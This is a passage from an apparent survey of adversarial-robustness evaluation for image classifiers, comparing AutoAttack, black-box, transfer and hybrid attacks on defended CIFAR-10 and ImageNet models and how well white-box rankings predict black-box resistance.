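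These methods work best when the surrogate resembles the target. If it doesn't, a poor starting image or a misleading set of directions can waste queries that an ordinary attack would have used better. Query counts also leave out the computation needed to train the surrogate. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that this computation is particularly heavy for ImageNet, so they don't treat fewer queries as a pure gain.

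Comparisons between hybrid and ordinary attacks should also account for what each attacker is allowed to use. Suya and colleagues took a query-based attack that had appeared weaker than a newer method and gave it access to surrogate models. The older attack then did better, overturning the newer paper's claim. Its earlier disadvantage came from lacking those models, not from how it searched.

### Costs and assumptions

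The compute figures below are for one image. The PGD and Auto-PGD figures are for each start, and targeted attacks repeat the computation for each target class.

| Attack | Access | Looks for | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradients | high loss within ε | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | loss is nearly linear across the budget |
| PGD, Auto-PGD | gradients | high loss within ε | about 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | gradients lead to a high enough maximum |
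| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | gradients | smallest change | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step, repeated for each weight c | the search finds a suitable c |
| DeepFool | gradients | nearby wrong label | a forward pass and class gradients per step | boundaries are nearly flat |
| FAB | gradients | smallest change | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per step, plus 3 forward passes per start | boundaries are nearly flat close to the image |
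| Transfer | surrogate | usually high loss within ε | no queries before submission; surrogate training and passes | surrogate and target make similar mistakes |
| NES, SPSA | scores | high loss within ε | 2 queries per random direction | scores change smoothly nearby |
| Square Attack | scores | wrong label within ε | 1 query per proposal | scores respond to square-shaped changes |
| Boundary, HopSkipJump, RayS | labels | smallest change | from 1 query per proposal to a batch per step | small moves along the boundary, or sign flips, lead closer to the original |
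| Hybrid | surrogate, plus scores or labels | depends on the attack | queries plus surrogate costs | surrogate gives useful guidance |

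## Results of running several attacks on the same models

Any of these search methods can miss adversarial examples that another would find. To see how much this matters, researchers run several attacks on the same defended models and compare the models' accuracy under each attack. Croce and Hein published the most detailed early comparison in 2020, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still use their four attacks.

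### AutoAttack and its first results

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run on any classifier without tuning. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 iterations;
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes;
- targeted FAB, also in 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, in one run of 5,000 queries.

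An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. At these settings, testing an image that withstands all four takes about 7,800 forward passes and 1,900 backward passes. Square Attack accounts for nearly two-thirds of the forward passes. Croce and Hein chose different kinds of attack because some classifiers almost completely defeat one kind. In their tests, at least one of the four always worked well.

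In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models (models with no random component) from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network from Qin and colleagues, which had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack. The original paper had reported 52.81%, using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 steps per image.

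On 45 of the 49 models, targeted Auto-PGD alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. FAB alone did so on 39, cross-entropy Auto-PGD on 21 and Square Attack on 17.

The table shows eight of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages of the 10,000 test images.

| Network from | Clean | Cross-entropy Auto-PGD | Targeted Auto-PGD | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
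|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03 | 51.72 | 49.32 | 49.81 | 58.12 | 49.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
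| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

### Ordinary adversarially trained models

The first four networks in the table come from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the resulting images correctly. On each of them, targeted Auto-PGD leaves the lowest accuracy. Accuracy under FAB is within about half a point of that, accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD is up to a few points higher, and accuracy under Square Attack is much higher than under the other three.

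On 15 of the 25 networks, cross-entropy Auto-PGD and FAB both came within five points of the joint figure. Nearly all of these 15 use some form of adversarial training. On 14 of the 15, FAB left 0.3 to 0.6 points more accuracy than targeted Auto-PGD did, and on the other it left 1.8 points more. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD left 0.5 to 3.9 points more than targeted Auto-PGD, and Square Attack left 7.1 to 10.3 points more.

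The size of Square Attack's shortfall depends on the data and the threat model. On an ImageNet network from Engstrom and colleagues, it left 46.8% accuracy and targeted Auto-PGD left 27.7%, a gap of 19 points. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of nine networks, beating targeted Auto-PGD by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and both attacks reduced accuracy on the ninth to zero. A black-box attack can therefore be stronger than a white-box one, even against a deterministic model. The two types can also give similar results on a randomised model, as in *DIGN* (2026), where the black-box attack left 75.69% accuracy and the white-box attack left 75.81%.

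In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) again found that Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They treat this as a check on the defence, because a black-box attack that beat the white-box ones would suggest that the gradients are unreliable.

### Models on which the attacks disagree widely

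The last four networks in the table show much larger gaps. Zhang and Xu's network is almost ten points more accurate than Carmon and colleagues' under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, but 23 points less accurate when all four attacks are combined. Square Attack alone would not have revealed the problem, because it left the two networks with 66.88% and 66.63% accuracy. Targeted Auto-PGD and FAB would each have revealed it alone.

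No attack was reliable on every model. Croce and Hein compared each of the four attacks with the strongest single attack on each model. Targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 percentage points behind, but the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy Auto-PGD. The 89-point gap occurred on the network from Pang and colleagues, which kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy Auto-PGD but 0% under two other attacks. Such gaps usually arise because the defence leaves one kind of search with little information to guide it.

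Even targeted Auto-PGD, the most reliable attack, missed many adversarial examples on a CIFAR-10 network from Xiao and colleagues. At a budget of 0.031, it left 32.34% accuracy, while Square Attack left 20.44%. FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. All four attacks together left 18.50%. An evaluator who had dropped Square Attack because it did poorly on ordinary CIFAR-10 models would have overestimated this model's robust accuracy by more than ten points.

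Gaps of this size still occur. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested MID, a defence meant to protect training data privacy, at a budget of 0.031 on 1,024 images. The two versions of Auto-PGD each left 0.9% accuracy, FAB left 16.9% and Square Attack left 88.8%. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to zero. Square Attack worked on an undefended network of the same type, reducing its accuracy to 0.2%. MID had therefore made the network much harder to attack through its scores, but had not made it robust.

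### Whether the attacks fool the same images

When a model's accuracy differs under two attacks, the weaker attack may have fooled only some of the images that the stronger one fooled, or it may have fooled some that the stronger one did not. The model's accuracy under both attacks combined, which counts only images classified correctly under each, limits how much the two sets of fooled images can differ.

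On Carmon and colleagues' network, targeted Auto-PGD caused errors on 3,015 of the correctly labelled images and Square Attack on 2,306, a difference of seven percentage points. The other three attacks, including Square Attack, together succeeded on only one image that targeted Auto-PGD had missed, so at least 2,305 of Square Attack's successes were on images where targeted Auto-PGD also succeeded.

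The other ordinary models are similar. On each of the 15, the other three attacks together succeeded on at most 24 images where targeted Auto-PGD failed.

The attacks overlap less on Wang and Zhang's network. FAB fooled 6,372 images, targeted Auto-PGD fooled 6,309, and all four attacks together fooled 6,589. FAB and targeted Auto-PGD must both have fooled at least 6,092 of the same images, since otherwise the two alone would have fooled more than 6,589. Each therefore fooled more than 95% of the images that the other fooled. The images that FAB missed still lowered the robustness estimate by about two points. On another network from the same paper, the other three attacks fooled 426 images that targeted Auto-PGD missed.

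These counts apply to one budget. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested whether the same images are easy for different attacks in general. For each attack, they ranked images by the smallest change with which it altered the predicted label. They did this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for three types of network trained without adversarial examples.

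The rankings from FGSM and an eight-step PGD attack were very similar, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.95. (A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.) FGSM also agreed well with attacks that work less like it, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and between 0.84 and 0.91 for JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels.

The attacks agreed much less on how large a change each image needed. Raina and Gales called an image robust if FGSM needed a change above 0.39 to alter its label, but they lowered this threshold to 0.10 for PGD. A single-step attack can therefore be a good guide to which images are easiest to fool even if it greatly underestimates how many an attacker can fool with a change of a given size.

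The study used only white-box attacks on undefended networks, so its result may not hold for defended networks or black-box attacks. The correlation is also limited as evidence about robust accuracy because it weights all images equally, including very easy and very hard ones, while only images near the budget can make two attacks' estimates differ.

### How similarly the attacks rank models

Spearman's rank correlation can also measure how far two attacks agree on the order of a group of models. The calculation places the n models in order under each attack and takes the difference d between each model's two places. If no models tie, the coefficient is

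ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Tied models each get the average of the ranks they span, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. A value of −1 means the models are in opposite orders in the two lists.

The table below gives rank correlations calculated from Croce and Hein's results, since they did not publish any. It covers first the 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, then only the 15 on which cross-entropy Auto-PGD and FAB both came within five points of the joint figure.

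| Pair of attacks | All 25 networks | 15 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD and FAB | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD and cross-entropy Auto-PGD | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD and Square Attack | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| FAB and cross-entropy Auto-PGD | −0.02 | 0.99 |
| FAB and Square Attack | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy Auto-PGD and Square Attack | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All four attacks ranked the 15 networks in nearly the same order. Some of this agreement follows from how the networks were chosen, since their accuracies under cross-entropy Auto-PGD and FAB had to be close to the joint figure. Square Attack was not used to choose them, so its correlation of 0.99 with targeted Auto-PGD is better evidence of agreement. It left accuracy seven to ten points higher but ranked the models in almost the same order.

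When all 25 networks are included, most of the agreement disappears. The correlation with the joint result of the four attacks is only 0.17 for cross-entropy Auto-PGD and 0.24 for Square Attack. It is above 0.99 for targeted Auto-PGD, partly because that attack produced most of the successes counted in the joint result.

A few models can change these coefficients a great deal. Leaving out the network from Chan and colleagues raises the correlation between targeted Auto-PGD and FAB from 0.80 to more than 0.99. The figures for all 25 networks depend on the particular mix of sound and broken defences from 2020, and a collection with fewer broken defences would show closer agreement.

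Attacks of different kinds can agree closely and still both rank weak networks too high. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD follows gradients and Square Attack doesn't use them, but the correlation between their results rises from 0.50 to 0.90 if we leave out the networks from Chan and colleagues and from Pang and colleagues that appear in the first table. Among the remaining 23, both attacks put Zhang and Xu's network first and Wang and Zhang's second, while the joint result of the four attacks puts them 17th and 22nd. Square Attack's top three were within 0.25 points of one another, so it did not clearly rank the two weak networks above the third, but its results gave no sign that they were weak.

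### Fifteen attacks on sixteen models

Dong and colleagues made a broader comparison at about the same time, with 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. They included transfer attacks and four score-based attacks that AutoAttack lacks, but left out FAB and the targeted version of Auto-PGD. The three score-based attacks they ran under the ℓ∞ norm (NES, SPSA and NATTACK) could make up to 20,000 queries per image.

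The table gives part of the results for the seven deterministic CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The basic iterative method is nearly the same as PGD but starts from the original image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also uses clean images. Convex is a training method with a proof of robustness for a smaller budget. ADP combines several networks whose predictions differ, and JPEG compresses each image before classifying it. DeepDefense trains a network so that it takes a larger change to the image to flip the predicted label.

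| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | Convex | ADP | JPEG | DeepDefense | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 48.3 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepFool | 56.5 | 60.6 | 32.9 | 28.7 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NES | 65.5 | 66.7 | 44.0 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SPSA | 61.1 | 64.9 | 39.7 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NATTACK | 48.6 | 55.8 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
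| Transfer, basic iterative method | 70.2 | 72.2 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 70.3 |

The best score-based attack, NATTACK, gave nearly the same results as the white-box iterative attack on the two strongest models. It left 48.6% accuracy on the PGD-trained model and 55.8% on TRADES, compared with 48.3% and 56.8% for the iterative attack. On ADP, NATTACK left accuracy almost ten points lower than the iterative attack did. NES uses the same kind of access as NATTACK but left 65.5% on the PGD-trained model, so the choice between these two score-based attacks mattered far more on that model than the choice between NATTACK and the white-box attack.

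NATTACK and the iterative attack agreed to within one point, but both probably overestimated the network's robust accuracy by about three points. Croce and Hein tested what was probably the same TRADES network, with the same clean accuracy of 84.9%, at the almost identical budget of 0.031. Their four attacks reduced its accuracy to 53.08%.

Rank correlations from this table are high even where the measured accuracies differ. Over the seven models, the basic iterative method has a correlation of 1.00 with DeepFool, NES and SPSA, and 0.97 with NATTACK. NES leaves the PGD-trained model with 17 points more accuracy than the iterative method does, but the order of the models is the same. However, the seven models are easy to rank because their robustness ranges from none to more than 50%. Two strong models, TRADES and the PGD-trained model, are harder to rank, and their order depends on the budget.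 Against white-box attacks, TRADES was ahead at a budget of 0.05 and behind at 0.15.

Transfer attacks ranked the models differently. Accuracy under the basic iterative method run directly on each model has a correlation of only 0.34 with accuracy under the same method run on a surrogate. Accuracy under the transfer attack correlates more strongly with clean accuracy (0.79), as we would expect from an attack that often fails. Dong and colleagues also used two surrogates, attacking TRADES with examples built on the PGD-trained model and every other model with examples built on TRADES.

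### Results from 2025 and 2026

Larger sets of comparable models now exist. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) retrained more than twenty defences in a single codebase and tested them all with PGD and AutoAttack. Most of the defences are fast versions of adversarial training that create each training example with a single gradient step. The current version of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) reproduces the benchmark's results for 21 methods, each averaged over three training runs.

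On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 2.0 to 6.3 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack for 19 of the 21 defences, 13.1 points higher for SSAT, and 14.7 points higher for ELLE. The rank correlation between PGD and AutoAttack was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100, far higher than the 0.17 between cross-entropy Auto-PGD and the joint result in 2020, probably mainly because this collection contains few defences on which PGD fails badly.

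PGD was much less useful for choosing among the best methods. Among the seven methods with AutoAttack accuracies between 49.44% and 50.49%, the rank correlation between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy was −0.39. PGD training with weight averaging came first under AutoAttack with 50.49% but had the lowest accuracy of the seven under PGD, 54.17%. LIET, a single-step method, had the highest accuracy under PGD, 55.97%, and came third under AutoAttack with 49.99%. With only seven methods, the correlation is too uncertain to show that PGD reverses the true order, but it gives no reason to rely on PGD to identify the best method.

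Some published figures for two attacks come from different networks. For their own method on a larger network, Mehouachi and Jabari report 51.31% accuracy under PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The corresponding clean accuracies are 81.67% and 79.81%, so the two results appear to come from separately trained networks. For RS-FGSM, another fast method, the same tables give 0.00% under PGD and 35.77% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD, so it is very unlikely to have left accuracy at 35.77% on the same networks that PGD reduced to 0.00%. More likely, training had collapsed in the networks tested with PGD but not in those tested with AutoAttack.

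The choice of attack also changes how much a new defence appears to help. Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal activations, and compared it with seven earlier additions to adversarial training. On one CIFAR-10 network, A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by 3.0 points under AutoAttack. CAS, one of the earlier methods, raised accuracy from 47.51% to 48.93% under 100-step PGD but lowered it from 44.28% to 43.40% under AutoAttack.

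Gonçalves and colleagues report results for 27 CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, combining three training methods with the plain network, A3 or one of the seven other additions. Across these networks, the rank correlation with AutoAttack is 0.71 for 100-step PGD and 0.55 for an ℓ∞ attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss. They also calculated a combined score, which counts an image as robust only if FGSM, both PGD attacks and the Carlini-Wagner attack all fail on it. This score has a correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack, so combining weaker attacks image by image brought the ranking closer to AutoAttack's. Accuracy was still lower under AutoAttack on every network.

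Some evaluators shorten AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks, and cuts the steps from 100 to 40. As a result, its reported accuracies are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The 2020 results partly support leaving out FAB. On the 15 ordinary models, omitting it would have changed the joint figure by at most 24 images in 10,000, as long as targeted Auto-PGD was kept. But FAB usually left those models with less accuracy than cross-entropy Auto-PGD did, and it was the strongest of the four attacks on Wang and Zhang's networks.

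The paper argues that its comparisons are fair because every model faces the same shortened attack. That holds only if shortening the attack raises each model's accuracy by about the same amount. When the leading methods are as close as the top seven in *FastAT Benchmark*, a half-point difference in that increase is enough to change their order.

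## Whether white-box rankings predict resistance to black-box attacks

Leaderboards such as RobustBench rank defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which relies mainly on the model's gradients. An outsider attacking a classifier through a web service can't access its gradients, so the service's operator may want to know whether a higher-ranked model is also harder to fool without them.

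Two quantities are easy to confuse here. One is the share of correctly labelled images that have an adversarial example within the budget. Call it V. With clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, V = 1 − R/C. The other is S, the share of correctly labelled images on which a particular attacker succeeds. S cannot exceed V if the attacker keeps to the budget, so

S = q × V

where q is the fraction of the vulnerable images on which that attacker finds an adversarial example. Suppose one model labels 80% of images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 60%. Then V is 25%, and an attacker with a q of 0.2 fools the model on 5% of the images it labels correctly. A second model might have a V of 50%, but if the same attacker's q against it is only 0.05, the attacker succeeds on 2.5%. The less robust model is then the safer one against this attacker. A white-box ranking predicts black-box success only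 as long as q varies less between models than V does.

### Fourteen black-box attacks on nine defended models

Djilani and colleagues tested the prediction on nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench. They used the leaderboard's 5,000 images and its ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and ran 14 untargeted attacks. Ten were transfer attacks, most of them running ten steps on an undefended surrogate. Two, Square Attack and the label-only SignFlip, used no surrogate and could make up to 1,000 queries per image. The other two were hybrids. BASES attacks ten undefended surrogates together and uses about 20 queries to adjust the weight of each. TREMBA trains a generator on four undefended surrogates, then uses up to about 4,000 queries to steer it.

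A preliminary test compared two ResNet-50 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. BASES succeeded on 81.08% of images against the undefended network and 2.83% against the adversarially trained one. TREMBA succeeded on 89.56% and 3.56%, respectively. Quadrupling the computation for both attacks made little difference against the adversarially trained network, where BASES succeeded on 2.56% of images and TREMBA on 5.24%.

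The table gives some of the results for the nine defended models. All columns except the first show success rates in per cent. Djilani and colleagues tabulate Square Attack results for only seven of the nine. MI-FGSM is a transfer attack that adds momentum to repeated gradient steps.

| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | BASES | TREMBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
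| Swin-L | 59.56 | 25.98 | 0.56 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 8.65 |
| Mixed model | 58.50 | 25.48 | 2.03 | 4.77 | 2.94 | – |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | 25.95 | 0.49 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 8.56 |
| Swin-B | 56.16 | 27.14 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82 | 28.01 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 8.90 |
| ViT-S | 48.08 | 34.76 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.54 | – |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14 | 42.87 | 1.34 | 2.35 | 3.22 | 15.09 |
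| ResNet-50 | 34.96 | 43.84 | 1.68 | 2.83 | 3.56 | 16.05 |
| ResNet-18 | 25.32 | 50.53 | 1.28 | 2.36 | 4.06 | 20.58 |

The two Swin and two ConvNeXt models combine adversarial training with large-scale pretraining and heavy data augmentation. The last three models in the table come from a 2020 paper and use plain adversarial training. The mixed model averages the outputs of a robust network and an undefended one.

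Excluding the mixed model, models that are more accurate under AutoAttack also tend to be more resistant to the black-box attacks. The rank correlation between accuracy under AutoAttack and resistance to Square Attack is 0.96 across the seven models with figures. Across the eight models other than the mixed one, the correlation is 0.88 for both BASES and TREMBA and 0.83 for MI-FGSM. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness.

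Square Attack follows the white-box order closely because q, its success rate divided by AutoAttack's, is nearly constant. It ranges from 0.32 to 0.41 across all seven models. These ratios are rough because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples and the black-box success rates count every changed label.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they would be with nine independent models, because four of the models share one training recipe and three share another. Most of the agreement comes from the gap between these two groups. The recipes differ in many ways besides accuracy under AutoAttack, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of white-box robustness from that of, for example, data augmentation.

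### Differences among the strongest models

Among models that share a recipe, the white-box ranking predicts little about robustness to most of the black-box attacks. Going from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L more than doubles the number of parameters and lowers AutoAttack's success rate from 28.01% to 25.95%, but Square Attack's only falls from 8.90% to 8.56%. The larger Swin model is also more robust than the smaller one under AutoAttack, but MI-FGSM, BASES, TREMBA and SignFlip all succeed slightly more often against it.

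Differences this small could be chance. On 5,000 images, a success rate of 8.6% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the spread among the four Swin and ConvNeXt models. Djilani and colleagues report much smaller margins of error because theirs include only the variation between three random seeds, not the variation from the choice of images. Testing every model on the same images makes the comparisons somewhat more precise than the standard error implies, but a gap of 0.1 points is only five images.

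Larger size helped more among the older models. Square Attack's success rate was 20.58% on ResNet-18 and 15.09% on WideResNet-50-2, and SignFlip and TREMBA also did worse on the larger network. Most of the gradient-based transfer attacks, however, did slightly better on it.

### Why the mixed model is easier to fool by transfer

The mixed model has the second-highest accuracy under AutoAttack, but seven of the transfer and hybrid attacks succeeded against it more often than against any of the three 2020 models. BASES showed the largest difference, with a success rate of 4.77% against the mixed model and at most 2.83% against the 2020 models. Including the mixed model lowers the rank correlation with AutoAttack from 0.88 to 0.42 for BASES and from 0.83 to 0.38 for MI-FGSM.

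Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, designed the model to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training usually costs. It reaches 81.48% on unaltered ImageNet images. For each class, it computes

p = (1 − α) · p_std + α · p_rob

where p_std and p_rob are the probabilities from the undefended (standard) and the robust network, and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Before mixing, the model rounds the standard network's output so that its favourite class gets probability 1 and every other class gets 0. The standard network therefore casts a single vote of weight 1 − α.

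That vote can overturn the robust network's answer only if the robust network is unsure. Let m be the robust network's confidence margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities. In the worst case the vote goes to the runner-up, and the robust network's answer still wins if α · m is greater than 1 − α, or

m > (1 − α)/α

With α at 0.6, the margin threshold is about 0.67. If the robust network gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05, its margin is 0.85, which is above the threshold. Even when the standard network gives "cat" a probability of 1, the combined scores are 0.54 for "dog" and 0.43 for "cat", so the answer stays "dog". If the robust network gives them 0.70 and 0.20, its margin is only 0.50. The same output from the standard network then produces 0.42 for "dog" and 0.52 for "cat", which changes the answer to "cat".

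Bai and colleagues observed that robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. They strengthened this tendency by transforming the robust network's scores, using three adjustable parameters. On unaltered images, the standard network can then correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes.

The same arrangement makes the mixed model vulnerable to transfer attacks. Perturbations built on an undefended surrogate often fool other undefended networks, and in the preliminary test MI-FGSM succeeded on 57.77% of images against the undefended ResNet-50. Such a perturbation can make the standard network favour a wrong class, and the mixed model then fails wherever the robust network's margin is too small. A purely adversarially trained model has no undefended part to exploit. Djilani and colleagues offer this explanation as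 a hypothesis and did not test the two halves separately.

The explanation is compatible with the mixed model's good result under AutoAttack. The model's V is about as low as Swin-L's, but the attacker's q is higher. The ratio of BASES's success rate to AutoAttack's is about 0.19 for the mixed model, 0.05 for Swin-L and 0.06 for ResNet-50.

The mixed model is more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though BASES has a higher success rate against it. If BASES changes at most 4.77% of the mixed model's labels, the model still labels at least 76.7% of the images correctly. The ResNet-50 labels only about 64% correctly before any attack.

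The reversal also depends on the perturbation budget. In the appendix to Djilani and colleagues' paper, the mixed model's disadvantage relative to the 2020 models shrinks at 8/255 and disappears at 16/255, although they describe their trends as consistent at larger budgets. At the largest budget, BASES succeeds on 10.12% of images against the mixed model and on 12.07% to 13.76% against the three 2020 models. Swin-L is still harder to fool than the mixed model, with a BASES success rate of 4.79%.

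### How the surrogate changes the result

Djilani and colleagues then repeated 11 of the attacks, replacing the undefended surrogates used so far with robust ones. The single-surrogate attacks used an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2, and the hybrids could also use Swin-B. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate with undefended surrogates and the second is with robust ones. LGV is a transfer attack that first trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it. The MI-FGSM figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because the undefended surrogate is a different network.

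| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-L | Mixed model | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62 → 15.96 | 0.98 → 12.44 | 0.60 → 9.67 | 2.00 → 7.59 | 0.51 → 8.94 |
| LGV | 87.39 → 81.34 | 2.17 → 2.78 | 1.05 → 1.60 | 2.57 → 4.90 | 1.10 → 1.57 |
| BASES | 81.08 → 17.94 | 2.36 → 11.95 | 1.16 → 12.02 | 4.77 → 11.77 | 1.26 → 12.55 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 → 67.54 | 4.06 → 10.58 | 1.47 → 4.94 | 2.94 → 5.33 | 1.25 → 4.40 |

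Against Swin-L, switching to robust surrogates raised the success rate of BASES from 1.26% to 12.55% with the same target and budget. Robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points on average across the 11 attacks and four defended targets, but lowered it by about 35 points against the undefended ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues also compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust networks are closer in direction to one another than to those of undefended networks, even across architectures.

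Switching from undefended to robust surrogates also changes the mixed model from the easiest of the four defended targets to attack to the hardest, even though the average success rate against it over the 11 attacks rises from 2.45% to 6.45%. With robust surrogates, LGV, TREMBA and an attack that applies the same perturbation to every image still succeed more often against the mixed model than against Swin-L.

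LGV's result fits the idea that the undefended half is the weak point. Its extra training destroyed the surrogate's robustness, and all ten versions that Djilani and colleagues checked had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attacker using LGV on a robust surrogate is therefore in effect attacking with undefended models, which explains why the attack still fools the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images but gains little against the defended models.

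BASES with robust surrogates succeeds slightly more often against Swin-L, the top model on the leaderboard, than against ResNet-18, the weakest of the nine. One likely reason is that BASES could use Swin-B as a surrogate, which shares Swin-L's architecture and training recipe. MI-FGSM, whose only surrogate was the less closely related WideResNet-101-2, kept the white-box order for these two models, with success rates of 8.94% against Swin-L and 12.44% against ResNet-18. A black-box attacker's chance of success thus depends partly on whether someone has published a model closely related to the target.

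### Transfer attacks on larger collections of models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the effect of surrogates on many more targets. They gathered 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models from RobustBench. After excluding the surrogates and a few models that did not work with every attack, they had 66 defended and 12 undefended targets for CIFAR-10, and 17 defended and 68 undefended targets for ImageNet. They ran nine transfer attacks at RobustBench's perturbation budgets.

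The surrogates for each dataset were undefended models and three defended models, which had the lowest, median and highest accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rate, averaged over attacks and targets.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
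|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Defended, lowest accuracy | 14.72 | 7.15 | 5.36 | 3.41 |
| Defended, median accuracy | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |
| Defended, highest accuracy | 22.23 | 8.27 | 7.75 | 4.38 |

Transfer attacks work best when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with undefended surrogates added 4.61 points of error, while the best with a defended surrogate added 17.19. Evaluations that use only undefended surrogates can therefore make defended models look much safer from transfer attacks than they are.

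The defended surrogate's robustness seems to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, spaced evenly across the white-box ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's white-box accuracy and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but an attacker evidently doesn't need the leaderboard's best model. Because the results are averaged over targets, they don't show whether the more robust of two defended targets also resists transfer attacks better.

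The study goes on to ask whether a defender should reveal that a model is defended. It treats the choice as a game in which the attacker picks a type of surrogate and the defender a type of target. For one attack on ImageNet, VNI-FGSM, the targets' error rates were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

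If the defender always uses a defended model and says so, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender keeps the choice secret and uses an undefended model about 22% of the time, the attacker can't reliably match the surrogate to the model, and the expected error rate falls to 36.07%. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points, which is far less than the effect of the surrogate. The calculation also ignores the risk that someone obtains the undefended model's weights.

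### Larger budgets and stronger query attacks

Low black-box success rates on defended models also depend on the attacker's budget. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in 14,950 evaluations. Most of its targets are undefended. In the transfer tests, only one of nine CIFAR-10 targets and three of 17 ImageNet targets were adversarially trained, so the overall ranking of attacks is weak evidence of which would work best on a defended model.

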